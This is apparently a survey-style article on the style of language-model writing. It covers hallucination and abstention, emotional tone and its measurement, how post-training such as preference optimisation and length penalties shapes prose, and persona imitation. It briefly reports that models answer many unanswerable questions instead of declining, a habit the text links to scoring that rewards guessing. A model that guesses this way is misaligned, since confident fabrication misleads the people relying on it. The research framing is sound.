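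A model may also answer a question despite internal signs that it has no answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. They compared each model's highest score for a first token that starts an answer with its highest score for one that starts a reply such as "I don't know". The difference between these scores was usually larger for answerable questions than for unanswerable ones, so the models carried information about which was which. Even so, they leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions on average.

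Nguyen and colleagues conclude that hallucination is a failure of control rather than of knowledge, but their results support a weaker claim. The difference in scores ranked a random answerable question above a random unanswerable one about 81% of the time, so the signal is often wrong. However, a small classifier that read the relevant parts of the network chose correctly between answering and declining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own scores did, so the models had some information they didn't use. This is compatible with the argument about tests, because training that rewards guessing could make a model ignore such signals.

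The argument about tests is plausible, but nobody in these studies trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules to see whether one hallucinated more. Kalai and colleagues also told the four models that declining would earn 75% or 90% of the credit for a right answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong one. Without the check, all four still guessed so often that they would have scored higher by always declining. Changing a test's instructions is therefore not enough, so the proposal also depends on developers training their models to respond to the stated scoring rule.

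Model text therefore contains fewer spelling and grammar errors than human text, but not fewer factual errors in general. When given source material, models can match clinicians on ordinary inaccuracies and sometimes omit less, but in the consent texts they invented information, which the physicians did not do. Without a source, the number of false statements depends heavily on how readily a model declines to answer, which varies widely among current models.

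## Emotional flatness: tone, range and change within a text

People who call model prose emotionally flat may mean that it is always cheerful, expresses few kinds of emotion, expresses emotion weakly, or hardly changes in mood. A text can have any one of these properties without the others. Each invented example below has five sentences, each scored from −1 (very negative) to 1 (very positive).

| Text | Sentence scores | Average tone | Average intensity | Average change |
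|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wedding speech | 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Advertisement | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Letter of complaint | −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Weather report | 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.18 |

Intensity here is the average distance from zero, and change is the average difference between neighboring sentences. The speech and the advertisement are equally cheerful, but only the speech varies, moving between calm and delight. The complaint is as steady as the advertisement but isn't cheerful.

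These scores don't measure range, the number of different emotions a text expresses. If the complaint moves from anger to disgust, fear and sadness, then back to anger, its range is wide even though every sentence scores −0.5. To measure range, researchers have to label each sentence with an emotion.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest tools for measuring tone are word lists. VADER contains several thousand words that people have rated from −4 to 4. It adds up the ratings in a text, partly reverses the rating of a word that follows "not", and converts the sum s into a score between −1 and 1 with the formula s / √(s² + 15). One word rated 2 gives a score of 0.46, and four such words give 0.90. A long text therefore gets a more extreme score than a short one in the same mood.

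The NRC Emotion Lexicon links words to eight emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and to positive or negative sentiment. LIWC, a commercial program, sorts words into more than 90 categories and calculates a tone score from 1 to 99, where a high score means positive. Counting words can mislead when context changes their meaning. For example, "I'm not happy" and "Great, another canceled train" both contain positive words but express displeasure.

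Trained classifiers take context into account. The GoEmotions classifier was trained on 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labeled with 28 categories, including "neutral", so it may be less reliable on other kinds of writing. *Beyond the “Feeling” of AI* (Mansfield, Laudenbach and Brown, 2026) gives the example of a cautious sentence about frost from an academic text, which the classifier rated 97% neutral. The rating did not reflect the words that limited the claim, such as "usually" and "at least", although these express the writer's attitude.

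A classifier that works on human text can also fail on model text. In *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, Alsadhan (2026) had six models write 60,000 tweets expressing ten emotions, including sarcasm and irony. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Medium, Llama 3 and Jais 30B, an Arabic-focused model. The table gives the average F1 score for recognizing the emotion. Guessing would score about 0.1.

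| Classifier trained on | Tested on human tweets | Tested on model tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Human tweets | 0.77 | 0.18 |
| Model tweets | 0.21 | 0.77 |

Some of the drop probably comes from the prompt, which told the models not to name the emotion or use a synonym. People were free to write "I'm so angry", so a classifier trained on their tweets could rely on such words.

The same instruction may explain some strange LIWC results. Human tweets expressing anger had a tone score of 1, as expected, but GPT-4o's scored 93. A model that has to convey anger without naming it may turn to sarcasm, as in "Love it when the neighbors start drilling at six". LIWC counts "love" as positive, so an angry tweet can still get a high tone score.

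### A more positive tone

Mansfield and colleagues applied GoEmotions labels to an expanded version of Reinhart and colleagues' parallel corpus, with continuations by 12 models instead of six. Across all genres, GPT-4o's text showed approval and admiration about twice as often as human text, and disapproval and sadness less often. The gap was wider in academic prose. A sentence can have several labels, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

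| Writer | Neutral | Approval | Optimism | Admiration | Disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.6% | 8.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 31.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 84.1% | 16.3% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.2% | 21.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.0% | 20.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o's academic prose expresses approval almost four times as often as people's does and optimism eight times as often, so it is not flat in the sense of being neutral. These figures may understate the difference, because the classifier applies the same "approval" label to a researcher's remark that something "may, in turn, have a positive impact" and to GPT-4o's much grander phrase "empowering us to address the pressing environmental and engineering challenges of our time".

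The models' mix of emotions is narrower, however. In the four emotional categories listed, disapproval makes up about 10% of the labels for human writing, 1% for GPT-4o's and 3% for GPT-5 Mini's. The models seldom criticized earlier work, as scholars regularly do.

Text from GPT-5 Mini, a 2025 model, was emotionally flatter than GPT-4o's. The share of neutral text was almost 19 percentage points higher, and admiration fell to slightly below the human level. But the text was still less neutral than human writing and expressed approval about twice as often. A model's emotional profile can evidently change a lot between releases, so GPT-4o's figures can't represent current models.

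Positive tone also appears in conversation. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models play people in a chatroom, including GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, three Llama models and two DeepSeek models. They compared almost 179,000 model messages with about 320,000 messages from two collections of human chats.

The models' simulated chat messages had higher VADER scores than the human ones, meaning a more positive tone, except that o3 did not differ significantly from people in one of the two collections. Yet by LIWC's count, the models' messages contained fewer emotional words, negations and expressions of disagreement. In a further test with Llama 3.1 8B, tone became more positive as the number of participants rose above five, perhaps because each cheerful message led to another.

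The human chats are an imperfect baseline. They come from paid strangers getting acquainted or discussing assigned reading, who were probably more polite than friends or colleagues would be. That would make the gap look smaller than it is. But the models were not always discussing the same topics as the people, and if the models' messages were longer, VADER would have given them more extreme scores for the same mood.

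*Comparing Human and Machine Generated Text for Sentiment* (Ha and O'Donoghue, 2024) had already found that machine text was slightly more positive than human text in answers to questions and in stories based on materials from psychology experiments.

### Simulated patients who worry more than actors

Language models are not emotionally flat in every situation. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* by Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), models playing patients were less calm than human actors in the same role. The researchers took 21 interviews about respiratory illness, with 1,095 exchanges, from the kind of session in which medical schools hire actors to play patients so that students can practice. They gave the clinicians' words to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had each model answer as the patient.

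A classifier with seven categories labeled each reply. The model figures below add the reported differences to the actors' shares.

| Emotion | Actors | Models (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 69.3% | 51.0% |
| Disgust | 13.5% | 20.4% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 13.8% |
| Fear | 2.6% | 9.5% |

The models were neutral less often than the actors, and the extra emotion was mostly negative. This contradicts the claims that models always sound positive and that they avoid strong emotions.

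Reply length can't fully explain why the models' share of neutral replies differed from the actors'. Longer replies have more room for an emotional phrase, and several models wrote about three times as many words as the actors, who averaged 12.9 per reply. But GPT-4o's replies were slightly shorter than the actors', at 11.8 words, and its share of neutral replies still differed from theirs by 22 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the actors, with a difference of 11 points.

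The setup may have encouraged the models to express emotion, because each received a summary of the patient's condition, including emotional state, that the program updated every four turns. The actors may also have been calmer than sick people would be. In both groups, the classifier's scores may reflect the subject as well as the mood, since a patient who coughs up green phlegm has to describe something disgusting even when speaking calmly. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues did not check their measures against the judgments of clinicians or trainers, and they describe the overall difference in emotions as small.

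*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that people now consistently perceive language models as more empathetic than humans in supportive conversations. Perceived empathy doesn't measure emotional range or change within a text, but this finding is hard to reconcile with a general lack of expressed emotion.

### Edits that add emotional words

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) studied 86 student essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students had revised their drafts after comments from an expert. The researchers asked GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to revise the same drafts in several ways, some with the expert's comments and some without.

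They then counted words from the NRC lexicon. The students' own revisions typically changed the rate of each emotion by less than 5%. When the models made general revisions, positive words rose by 37% to 54%, trust-related words by 17% to 53%, and negative words by 24% to 38%. These increases are smaller than the rough doubling of both positive and negative language described in the paper's introduction. The increases were larger when the models didn't receive the expert's comments.

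A rise in both positive and negative words is evidence against flatness, but part of it may come from denser prose. The models also used 57% to 90% more adjectives and 40% to 60% fewer pronouns. Pronouns don't express emotions, so replacing them with adjectives and nouns leaves more room for words on the list. Take two invented sentences:

- "I think they might crash."
- "Potential collisions remain a serious danger."

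The first has one alarming word out of five. The second has at least two out of six, but it hardly sounds more frightened.

Text can also contain more emotional words without expressing stronger opinions. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o mini. Essays by people who relied heavily on the model were 69% more likely to take no side than essays by people without access. Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and less in their own voice.

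### Intensity on social media

Climate change provokes strong feelings online, so it is a good subject for testing whether models tone down emotions. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency of Responses and Continuations Generated by Large Language Models*, took 12,200 posts about climate change from Twitter and 10,900 from Reddit. Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku either replied to each post or continued it as if they were its author.

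In both tasks, text from all four models was less emotionally intense than the original posts. The models often responded to anger, disgust, fear or sadness with neutral text, and sometimes with joy or surprise. Only 34% of Gemma's continuations of angry posts were still angry, and 38% of its continuations of frightened posts were still frightened.

The continuations are a fairer test than the replies, because a person replying to a frightened stranger may also try to sound calm. But even these figures lack a comparison with what the original writers wrote next. The label "angry" applies only to the post so far, and the writer might well have continued in a milder tone. Without that comparison, we can't tell how far 34% is below the human rate.

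The measure of intensity is also indirect. Xu and colleagues used the probability that a classifier assigned to each emotion, which measures confidence that the emotion is present, not how strong it is. "I'm slightly annoyed" may get as high a probability as a furious outburst because it is clearly about annoyance. The finding that models turn negative emotions into neutral ones is therefore more secure than the finding that they express the remaining emotions weakly.

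### A narrower range in fiction

Short stories need conflict and surprise, so a lack of them matters more in a story than in an abstract. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, including its base version and three stages of tuning. They cut each human-written story after 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of its length, had the model write the rest, and compared the result with the author's ending. They gave every sentence one emotion label, using a version of GoEmotions that they had adapted to literature.

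Human stories differ widely in this respect, as the share of sentences expressing conflict, surprise or curiosity shows.

| Human stories | Number | Conflict, surprise or curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker*, 1945 to 2019 | 3,023 | 41.0% |
| Stories from writing workshops | 230 | 26.5% |
| StoryStar, a self-publishing site | 100 | 23.2% |

The tuned versions wrote fewer such sentences and more neutral ones, while the other groups of emotions stayed fairly stable. The gap was largest for *The New Yorker* and smaller for the two amateur collections. A model that used these emotions in 22% of its sentences would seem very flat beside a *New Yorker* story and almost normal beside one from StoryStar.

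The model also moved between subjects more evenly. Li and colleagues measured how much the distance between the embeddings of consecutive sentences varied within a text. For the *New Yorker* stories, it varied 8% less in the base model's endings than in the human ones, and 15% less after training on example responses. People were more likely to stay on one subject for several sentences and then jump to another.

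These results come from one model family and depend on a classifier trained on human writing. Its labels agreed fairly well with human judgments (0.68, where 1 is perfect). The researchers argue that its errors affect human and model text equally, but Alsadhan's results show why this needs to be checked for each classifier.

Alsadhan's study also shows that models can produce ten distinguishable emotions when a prompt names them. Classifiers trained and tested on one model's tweets at a time recognized the emotion with an F1 score of 0.95 for GPT-4o, 0.93 for Gemini and 0.72 for Llama 3, the lowest of the six models. A narrow range in models' stories therefore reflects which emotions they produce when the prompt doesn't specify any. The high scores may even result from uniformity, because an emotion is easy to recognize if a model expresses it the same way every time.

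### Rewriting a text in a neutral tone

One proposed method for detecting model text relies on emotional flatness. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, start from the idea that a neutral rewrite should change an emotional text a great deal and an already flat text very little. The basic test has four steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the text five times, following instructions such as "Rewrite this objectively and without emotion."
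2. A language model estimates how negative, neutral and positive the original and each rewrite are.
3. The program adds up the absolute differences between the logarithms of these estimates, and averages the result over the five rewrites.
4. If the average is below a set threshold, the program classifies the text as model-written.

Here is an invented example with one rewrite per text.

| Text | Negative, neutral, positive | After the rewrite | Distance |
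|---|---|---|---|
| Person's restaurant review | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 2.51 |
| Model's restaurant review | 0.10, 0.70, 0.20 | 0.08, 0.75, 0.17 | 0.45 |

For the person's review, the distance is |ln(0.70/0.20)| + |ln(0.20/0.70)| + |ln(0.10/0.10)| = 1.25 + 1.25 + 0 = 2.51 before rounding the parts.

The method works fairly well as a detector. On news articles by GPT-5.2, its F1 score was 0.79 for passages of 64 tokens and 0.92 for passages of 1,024. But this doesn't prove that emotion causes the difference, because the method also scored above 0.8 on code by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and code contains hardly any emotion to remove. A simpler explanation for part of the result is that GPT-4 makes fewer changes of any kind to text that already resembles its own.

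Li and colleagues measured change within a text more directly. They gave each sentence a sentiment score and averaged the differences between neighboring sentences, as in the last column of this section's first table. The average was about 0.15 for texts by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, about half the human average of about 0.31. They used 100 texts of each kind in each of five fields: news, code, student essays, academic abstracts, and restaurant and shop reviews. Both models are now old, and another language model did the scoring.

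This average can't distinguish small fluctuations from a large, gradual change. A story whose ten sentences climb steadily from −0.9 to 0.9 changes by 0.2 at each step, and so does one that alternates between 0 and 0.2. To track mood across the whole story, researchers who study plots smooth the scores into a curve called an emotional arc. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) cites earlier work in which model stories were "homogeneously positive" and had less tension and flatter arousal (how calm or agitated the text is) than human stories.

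### Which claims hold, and in which genres

The claim about positive tone has the broadest support. It holds for academic prose and simulated small talk, and the climate posts are consistent with it because models softened negative emotions there. It does not hold when models play patients, a role that can call for distress. The essay revisions support it only partly, because negative words increased too.

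Language models plausibly express a narrower range of emotion than human writers in literary fiction and in academic prose, where disapproval is rare. Models can express many emotions on request, so any narrowing is only a tendency.

Language models write less emotionally than people in some kinds of text but not in others. They toned down angry and frightened posts about the climate, but they were less neutral than people in academic prose and when writing as patients, and they added emotional words to essays.

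"Flat" may best be defined as having less emotional change within a text. The sentence-level evidence that model text is flat in this sense covers several kinds of nonfiction, but it comes from one study of two older models. None of these studies tracked mood through long texts by the models of late 2026.

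## Why trained models write this way

Base models wrote more like people than instruction-tuned models did in several comparisons, including those of grammar and of emotion in fiction. Researchers therefore look for the causes mainly in the later stages of training. The table lists the main candidates.

| Possible cause | Possible effect on writing | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Differences that base models already have | Comparisons of base models with people |
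| Example responses | Less varied content | Measurements before and after this stage in one model family |
| Ratings by people or programs | Favored words, familiar wording | Experiments on raters, with the effect on models inferred |
| Length penalty | Shorter, denser grammar | Controlled training experiment on one small model |
| Mathematics and code | Denser grammar | Correlation |
| Safety training | Safer and more similar stories | A suggestion that nobody has tested |
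| Decoding settings | More or less repetition | Direct experiments, usually with small effects |

### Training text and decoding settings

According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), training data, architecture and tokenization don't explain the overuse of words such as "delve".

But some other differences exist before tuning. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026) measures how often people and 16 models repeat grammatical rules from the previous turn of a conversation. Compared with people, all eight base models leaned toward repeating rarer rules, seven of them significantly. The eight tuned models had no common pattern. Four leaned toward frequent rules, one leaned toward rarer ones, and three didn't differ clearly from people.

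Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, sampled from every training stage of Olmo 3 7B with the same decoding settings (a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95). The fully trained versions produced much less varied output than the base model, and the decoding settings can't explain this difference because they were the same at every stage.

### Example responses

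Olmo 3 suits this kind of study because its developer released a version of the model from each stage of training. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks, from summaries to stories, and measured the average distance between the answers' embeddings. The table shows how much of the base model's diversity each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

| Version | Example responses | Preference pairs | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
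|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety before it received any preference training, so that training can't be the only cause. It had already learned from example responses written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct version started from Think's first stage, then learned from a wider set of examples and regained some variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that taking examples from few sources causes the loss. That is plausible, but the study didn't isolate the number of sources, because the two sets of examples also differed in content and format. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) also finds that training on examples can raise or lower variety, depending on the model and the data.

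The loss was in meaning, not vocabulary. For stories, Think's average distance between embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of lexical diversity rose from 0.23 to 0.80. (The low starting figure may partly reflect loops, which base models fall into easily at low temperatures.)

RL-Zero skipped the first two stages and was trained only with automated rewards, which some versions received for correct mathematics or working code. Its writing kept most of its variety, but perhaps only because training changed it little. An automated judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with more than 97% for Think and Instruct.

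### How preference training works

After learning from examples, a model can produce many acceptable answers to the same request. Preference training changes how probable each one is:

1. The model writes two or more answers to a request.
2. A person, or another model acting as judge, picks the better one.
3. Developers train a reward model, a program that scores answers, to give chosen answers higher scores than rejected ones.
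4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the high-scoring ones.

Step 3 usually assumes that the chance of a rater picking answer A over answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

Without a limit, step 4 would push the model toward whatever scores highest, however strange. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The algorithm maximizes:

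average reward − β × KL(p, p₀)

Here p₀(y) is the probability of text y under the starting model and p(y) is its new probability. KL(p, p₀) is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the texts that the new model writes, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the line above turns the quantity to maximize into β ln Z − β × KL(p, p*). KL is never negative and equals zero only when p and p* are the same, so p* is the optimum.

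Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method behind the "preference pairs" column for Olmo, skips the separate reward model but aims at the same optimum.

### What happens if raters favor familiar wording

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and that this preference ends up in the ratings. They split the reward into two parts:

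r(y) = quality(y) + α ln p₀(y)

If α is above zero, raters prefer the more probable of two equally good texts. Since exp((α/β) ln p₀) is the same as p₀ raised to the power α/β, the optimum becomes:

p*(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(quality(y)/β)

Suppose two phrasings are equally good, the starting model uses them 60% and 40% of the time, and α is twice β, so the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives 77% and 23%. A temperature of one third would have the same effect on these two probabilities, but training changes the model itself.

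To test for such a preference, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The answer with the more probable wording tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using those from the GLM 4.5 base model.

This is a correlation in existing ratings. Equally correct answers can differ in quality, so raters may have been rewarding clearer writing that also happened to be more probable.

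The data support the direction of the sharpening, but the estimate also can't show how strong it is. The formula uses the log-probability of a whole text, but the researchers fitted α to the average per token. For a 200-token answer and a β of 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives an exponent of 6.7. Dividing by the number of tokens, as the fitted average requires, gives 1 + 0.57/(0.1 × 200), or about 1.03, which would leave the 60% and 40% almost unchanged.

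### What their prompt recovers

Zhang and colleagues propose a prompt that asks for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, and the probability of each. The table gives diversity scores averaged across models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each score is one minus the mean cosine similarity, multiplied by 100.

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer at a time | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
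| Several answers at once | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Several answers with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for several answers at once, which gives the model a record of its earlier ones, accounts for most of the gain, from 59% of it for stories to 89% for jokes. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that the full method does about as well as asking for all the answers, or worse.

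In a separate test on Tulu 3 70B, diversity fell from 22.5 in the base model to 5.3 after preference training. The new prompt raised it to about 15, two thirds of the base level. So the tuned model could still produce much of that variety, and training had mainly changed what it wrote by default. But the prompt might work equally well if narrow example responses had caused the loss, so its success is weak evidence about the raters' role.

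### Favored words and the people who rate them

To find words that tuning makes more common, Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, had the base and tuned versions of six models continue 42,000 medical abstracts from 2012 to 2021. The models, which had 4 to 8 billion parameters, came from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Yi 1.5 families. The researchers recorded how often each word appeared in short windows of text and gave it a score:

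score = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

I, B and H are the shares of windows containing the word in text from the tuned model, the base model and people. If I, B and H are 8%, 3% and 2%, the score is min(6, 5) − 1 = 4 percentage points. A word scores above zero only if the tuned model uses it more often than both the base model and people do.

The top 20 words included "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial", but the top three were "to", "these" and "this". Tuned text had higher overall scores than base text in every model family, by a factor of 1.19 for Llama 3.1 and up to 1.73 for Falcon 3. These ratios are hard to interpret because the overall score squares each word's score, so it counts words that tuned models underuse as well as words they overuse.

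Most tuned versions also shifted from words of Germanic origin toward words from French and Latin, such as "enhance". Llama's nouns and adverbs shifted the same way, but it used fewer nouns and adverbs, so its overall share of French and Latin words fell. Ming and colleagues suggest that tuning may favor a "language of prestige". They acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of example responses from that of ratings.

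Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested directly whether raters prefer the words that tuned models overuse. They first compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and found, for example, that "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words. They then showed people pairs of abstracts written by the tuned model from the same keywords, one with many overused words and one with few. Most participants were in Africa, because companies often hire raters in poorer countries. In 4,039 ratings, participants chose the abstract with more overused words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

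The formulas above give a rough estimate of the effect such a small preference could have. A 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1. With a β of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred abstract by about 2.6, but use of "underscore" rose by a factor of 29. Unless β was much smaller, something else must have contributed, such as the example responses or an automated rater that exaggerated the preference.

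Automated raters exaggerate some preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared human choices with those of four reward models and three language models acting as judges, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one property, such as length or jargon. For both jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices differed from the majority human choice in more than half of the comparisons. The ratings they had learned from favored jargon only slightly. When just one of two answers used jargon, people had chosen it 54.4% of the time.

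Retraining the reward models on extra pairs that marked such answers as worse reduced the average disagreement across all five properties from 39.4% to 32.5%. This is experimental evidence that rating data affects which answers a reward model scores highly. The experiment didn't measure whether those scores then affect a language model's style, though that follows from how preference training works.

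### Length penalties, mathematics and code

The evidence for a length penalty is more direct. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to turn descriptions of events into sentences. A correct sentence earned 1 point, minus a penalty λ for each token. The model could write "the book that the professor wrote" or, with one fewer token, "the book the professor wrote", and both counted as correct.

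If two sentences are equally correct, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of the shorter one by exp(λΔ/β), where Δ is the number of tokens saved. The largest penalty λ in the experiment was 0.1, and β was either 0.04 or zero. With a β of 0.04, saving one token multiplies the odds by exp(2.5), or about 12, so a model that used the shorter sentence half the time would use it 92% of the time. With a β of zero, only the length of training limits the shift.

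The experiment matched this prediction. With β at zero, even the smallest penalty made the model omit an optional "that" more than 98% of the time in the constructions it was trained on. With β at 0.04, the change was more gradual. People use both forms, depending on context.

The preference spread to similar constructions that the model hadn't practiced, such as "sure (that) the door was locked". But of four unrelated constructions tested, only one shifted, from "the roof of the old house" to "the old house's roof", and only with β at zero. So a length penalty can cause denser grammar, but this experiment on a small model doesn't show that the penalty changes a model's whole style.

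Clark and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code has a similar effect in large models. Such training rewards correct answers whether or not they are easy for a person to read, and limits on text length favor compression. They collected chats, coding sessions and essays from nine recent models, including Claude Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5. All nine used more unusual word combinations than people did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". Most also stacked more nouns together in conversation.

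In the Olmo 3 family, several of these features were least common in the base model, more common in the Instruct version and most common in the Think version, which was trained to reason before answering. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't confirm it. Instruct started from an early Think model, so it isn't a halfway stage between the base model and Think, and the versions were also trained on different examples. A proper test would train two copies of a model on the same mathematics, with a length penalty for only one, and then compare their ordinary prose.

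These habits can also decrease. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of features that make text harder to read, although the uncertainty intervals were clearly separate in only eight.

### Variation, resemblance and unexplained habits

Preference training can explain why models differ even if their raters have the same tastes. In the example with two phrasings, halving β raises the exponent from 3 to 5, which increases the share of the more common phrasing from 77% to 88%. Companies also choose different training examples, raters and length penalties.

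Sharpening could also make models from different companies more alike without any copying. If two base models each use the two phrasings 60% and 40% of the time, they choose the same one in 52% of cases. After cubing, that rises to 65%. Models may also become alike more directly, by training on text from the same models. Olmo's example responses came from models by OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so it could have picked up their habits before any preference training. Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can't tell how much each process contributes.

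Sharpening doesn't explain several other findings well. It makes probable texts more probable, so it can't easily turn a rare word like "underscore" into a common one, or account for the unusual word combinations in recent models. Base models also give high probability to repetitive text, so sharpening alone should narrow a model's vocabulary, but many tuned models use a wider vocabulary than people do. These habits require examples or rewards that favor particular kinds of wording. Differences already present in base models need another explanation, either in the training text or in how models learn from it.

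The recurring story names are also hard to explain, because "Elias" was rare in Olmo's training data. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training steers models toward safe stories, which would make safety training part of the cause. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can't isolate the effect of safety training, since tuning usually includes other training too. Researchers would have to tune two copies of the same base model, leave the safety data out of one, and compare the stories the two models write.

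## Asking a model to write as a particular person

A tuned model has a default style, but users can ask it to write like a particular person by describing the person, pasting in some of their emails, or both. Before researchers can judge the result, they have to decide what a good imitation must match.

### Average, spread and differences between people

Suppose an office worker named Nora misspells one word in forty. Her 400-word emails would contain ten misspellings on average, fewer when she is rested and more when she is tired. The table shows the number of misspellings in five of her emails and in five from each of three imitations.

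| Writer | Misspellings in five emails | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 3, 5, 8, 14, 20 | 10 | 6.2 |
| Model with its usual spelling | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with a fixed rate | 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10 | 0.6 |
| Calibrated model | 4, 4, 9, 13, 20 | 10 | 6.0 |

Persona-calibrated generation is model writing whose features, including mistakes and emotion, match a given person's in both average and spread. If a feature has an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ across Nora's texts, it should have the same μ and σ across the texts the model writes as her. A model that produces the feature at the same rate in every text can match her average, but not the variation between her good and bad days.

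When a model writes as many different people, their averages should also differ as much as the real people's do. Suppose three colleagues average 0, 2 and 10 misspellings per email. A model that gives each of them 4 has the right overall average but no differences between people. A model that moves everyone halfway toward the overall average, to 2, 3 and 7, gets each person within three misspellings of their real average, but it cuts the variance between people from 18.7 to 4.7, a quarter of what it was. By the law of total variance, the emails as a whole then vary too little, even if each person's emails vary by the right amount.

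The standard also depends on which features researchers count. If Nora makes ten typos in each email and always spells "definitely" as "definately", a model that adds ten random typos to each email matches her number of mistakes but not that habit. To detect the difference, researchers have to count that misspelling as a separate feature.

A persona prompt, which describes a person and asks the model to write as that person, is one way to attempt all this, though it may not work. Literary pastiche, the imitation of a well-known author, is held to a lower standard. A Hemingway pastiche succeeds if readers recognize the short sentences, even if it uses them far more often than Hemingway did. Pastiche is also easier for a model, since the training text probably includes the author's books and a lot of commentary on them.

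Copying a person's opinions is different from copying their writing. In *Synonymix*, Chen and Kumar (2026) judged groups of 30 simulated people by their answers to 108 questions from a US social survey. A model could choose all the same answers as a particular person without reproducing that person's spelling mistakes.

### Descriptions and examples on social media

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared five levels of help for models writing as particular users. Nine models with downloadable weights wrote one-sentence replies to real posts as those users. Eight had 4 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Apertus, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The ninth was Llama 3.1 70B. The users were 250 people on X, 492 people on a Reddit politics forum and 59 clusters of similar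 Bluesky accounts, each treated as one user.

The models received the following:

1. Only the post to answer
2. A description of the user as well, which GPT-4o wrote from the user's earlier replies
3. Ten of the user's replies as well
4. Context from the user's earlier posts on similar subjects as well
5. All of the above, after further training on collected replies

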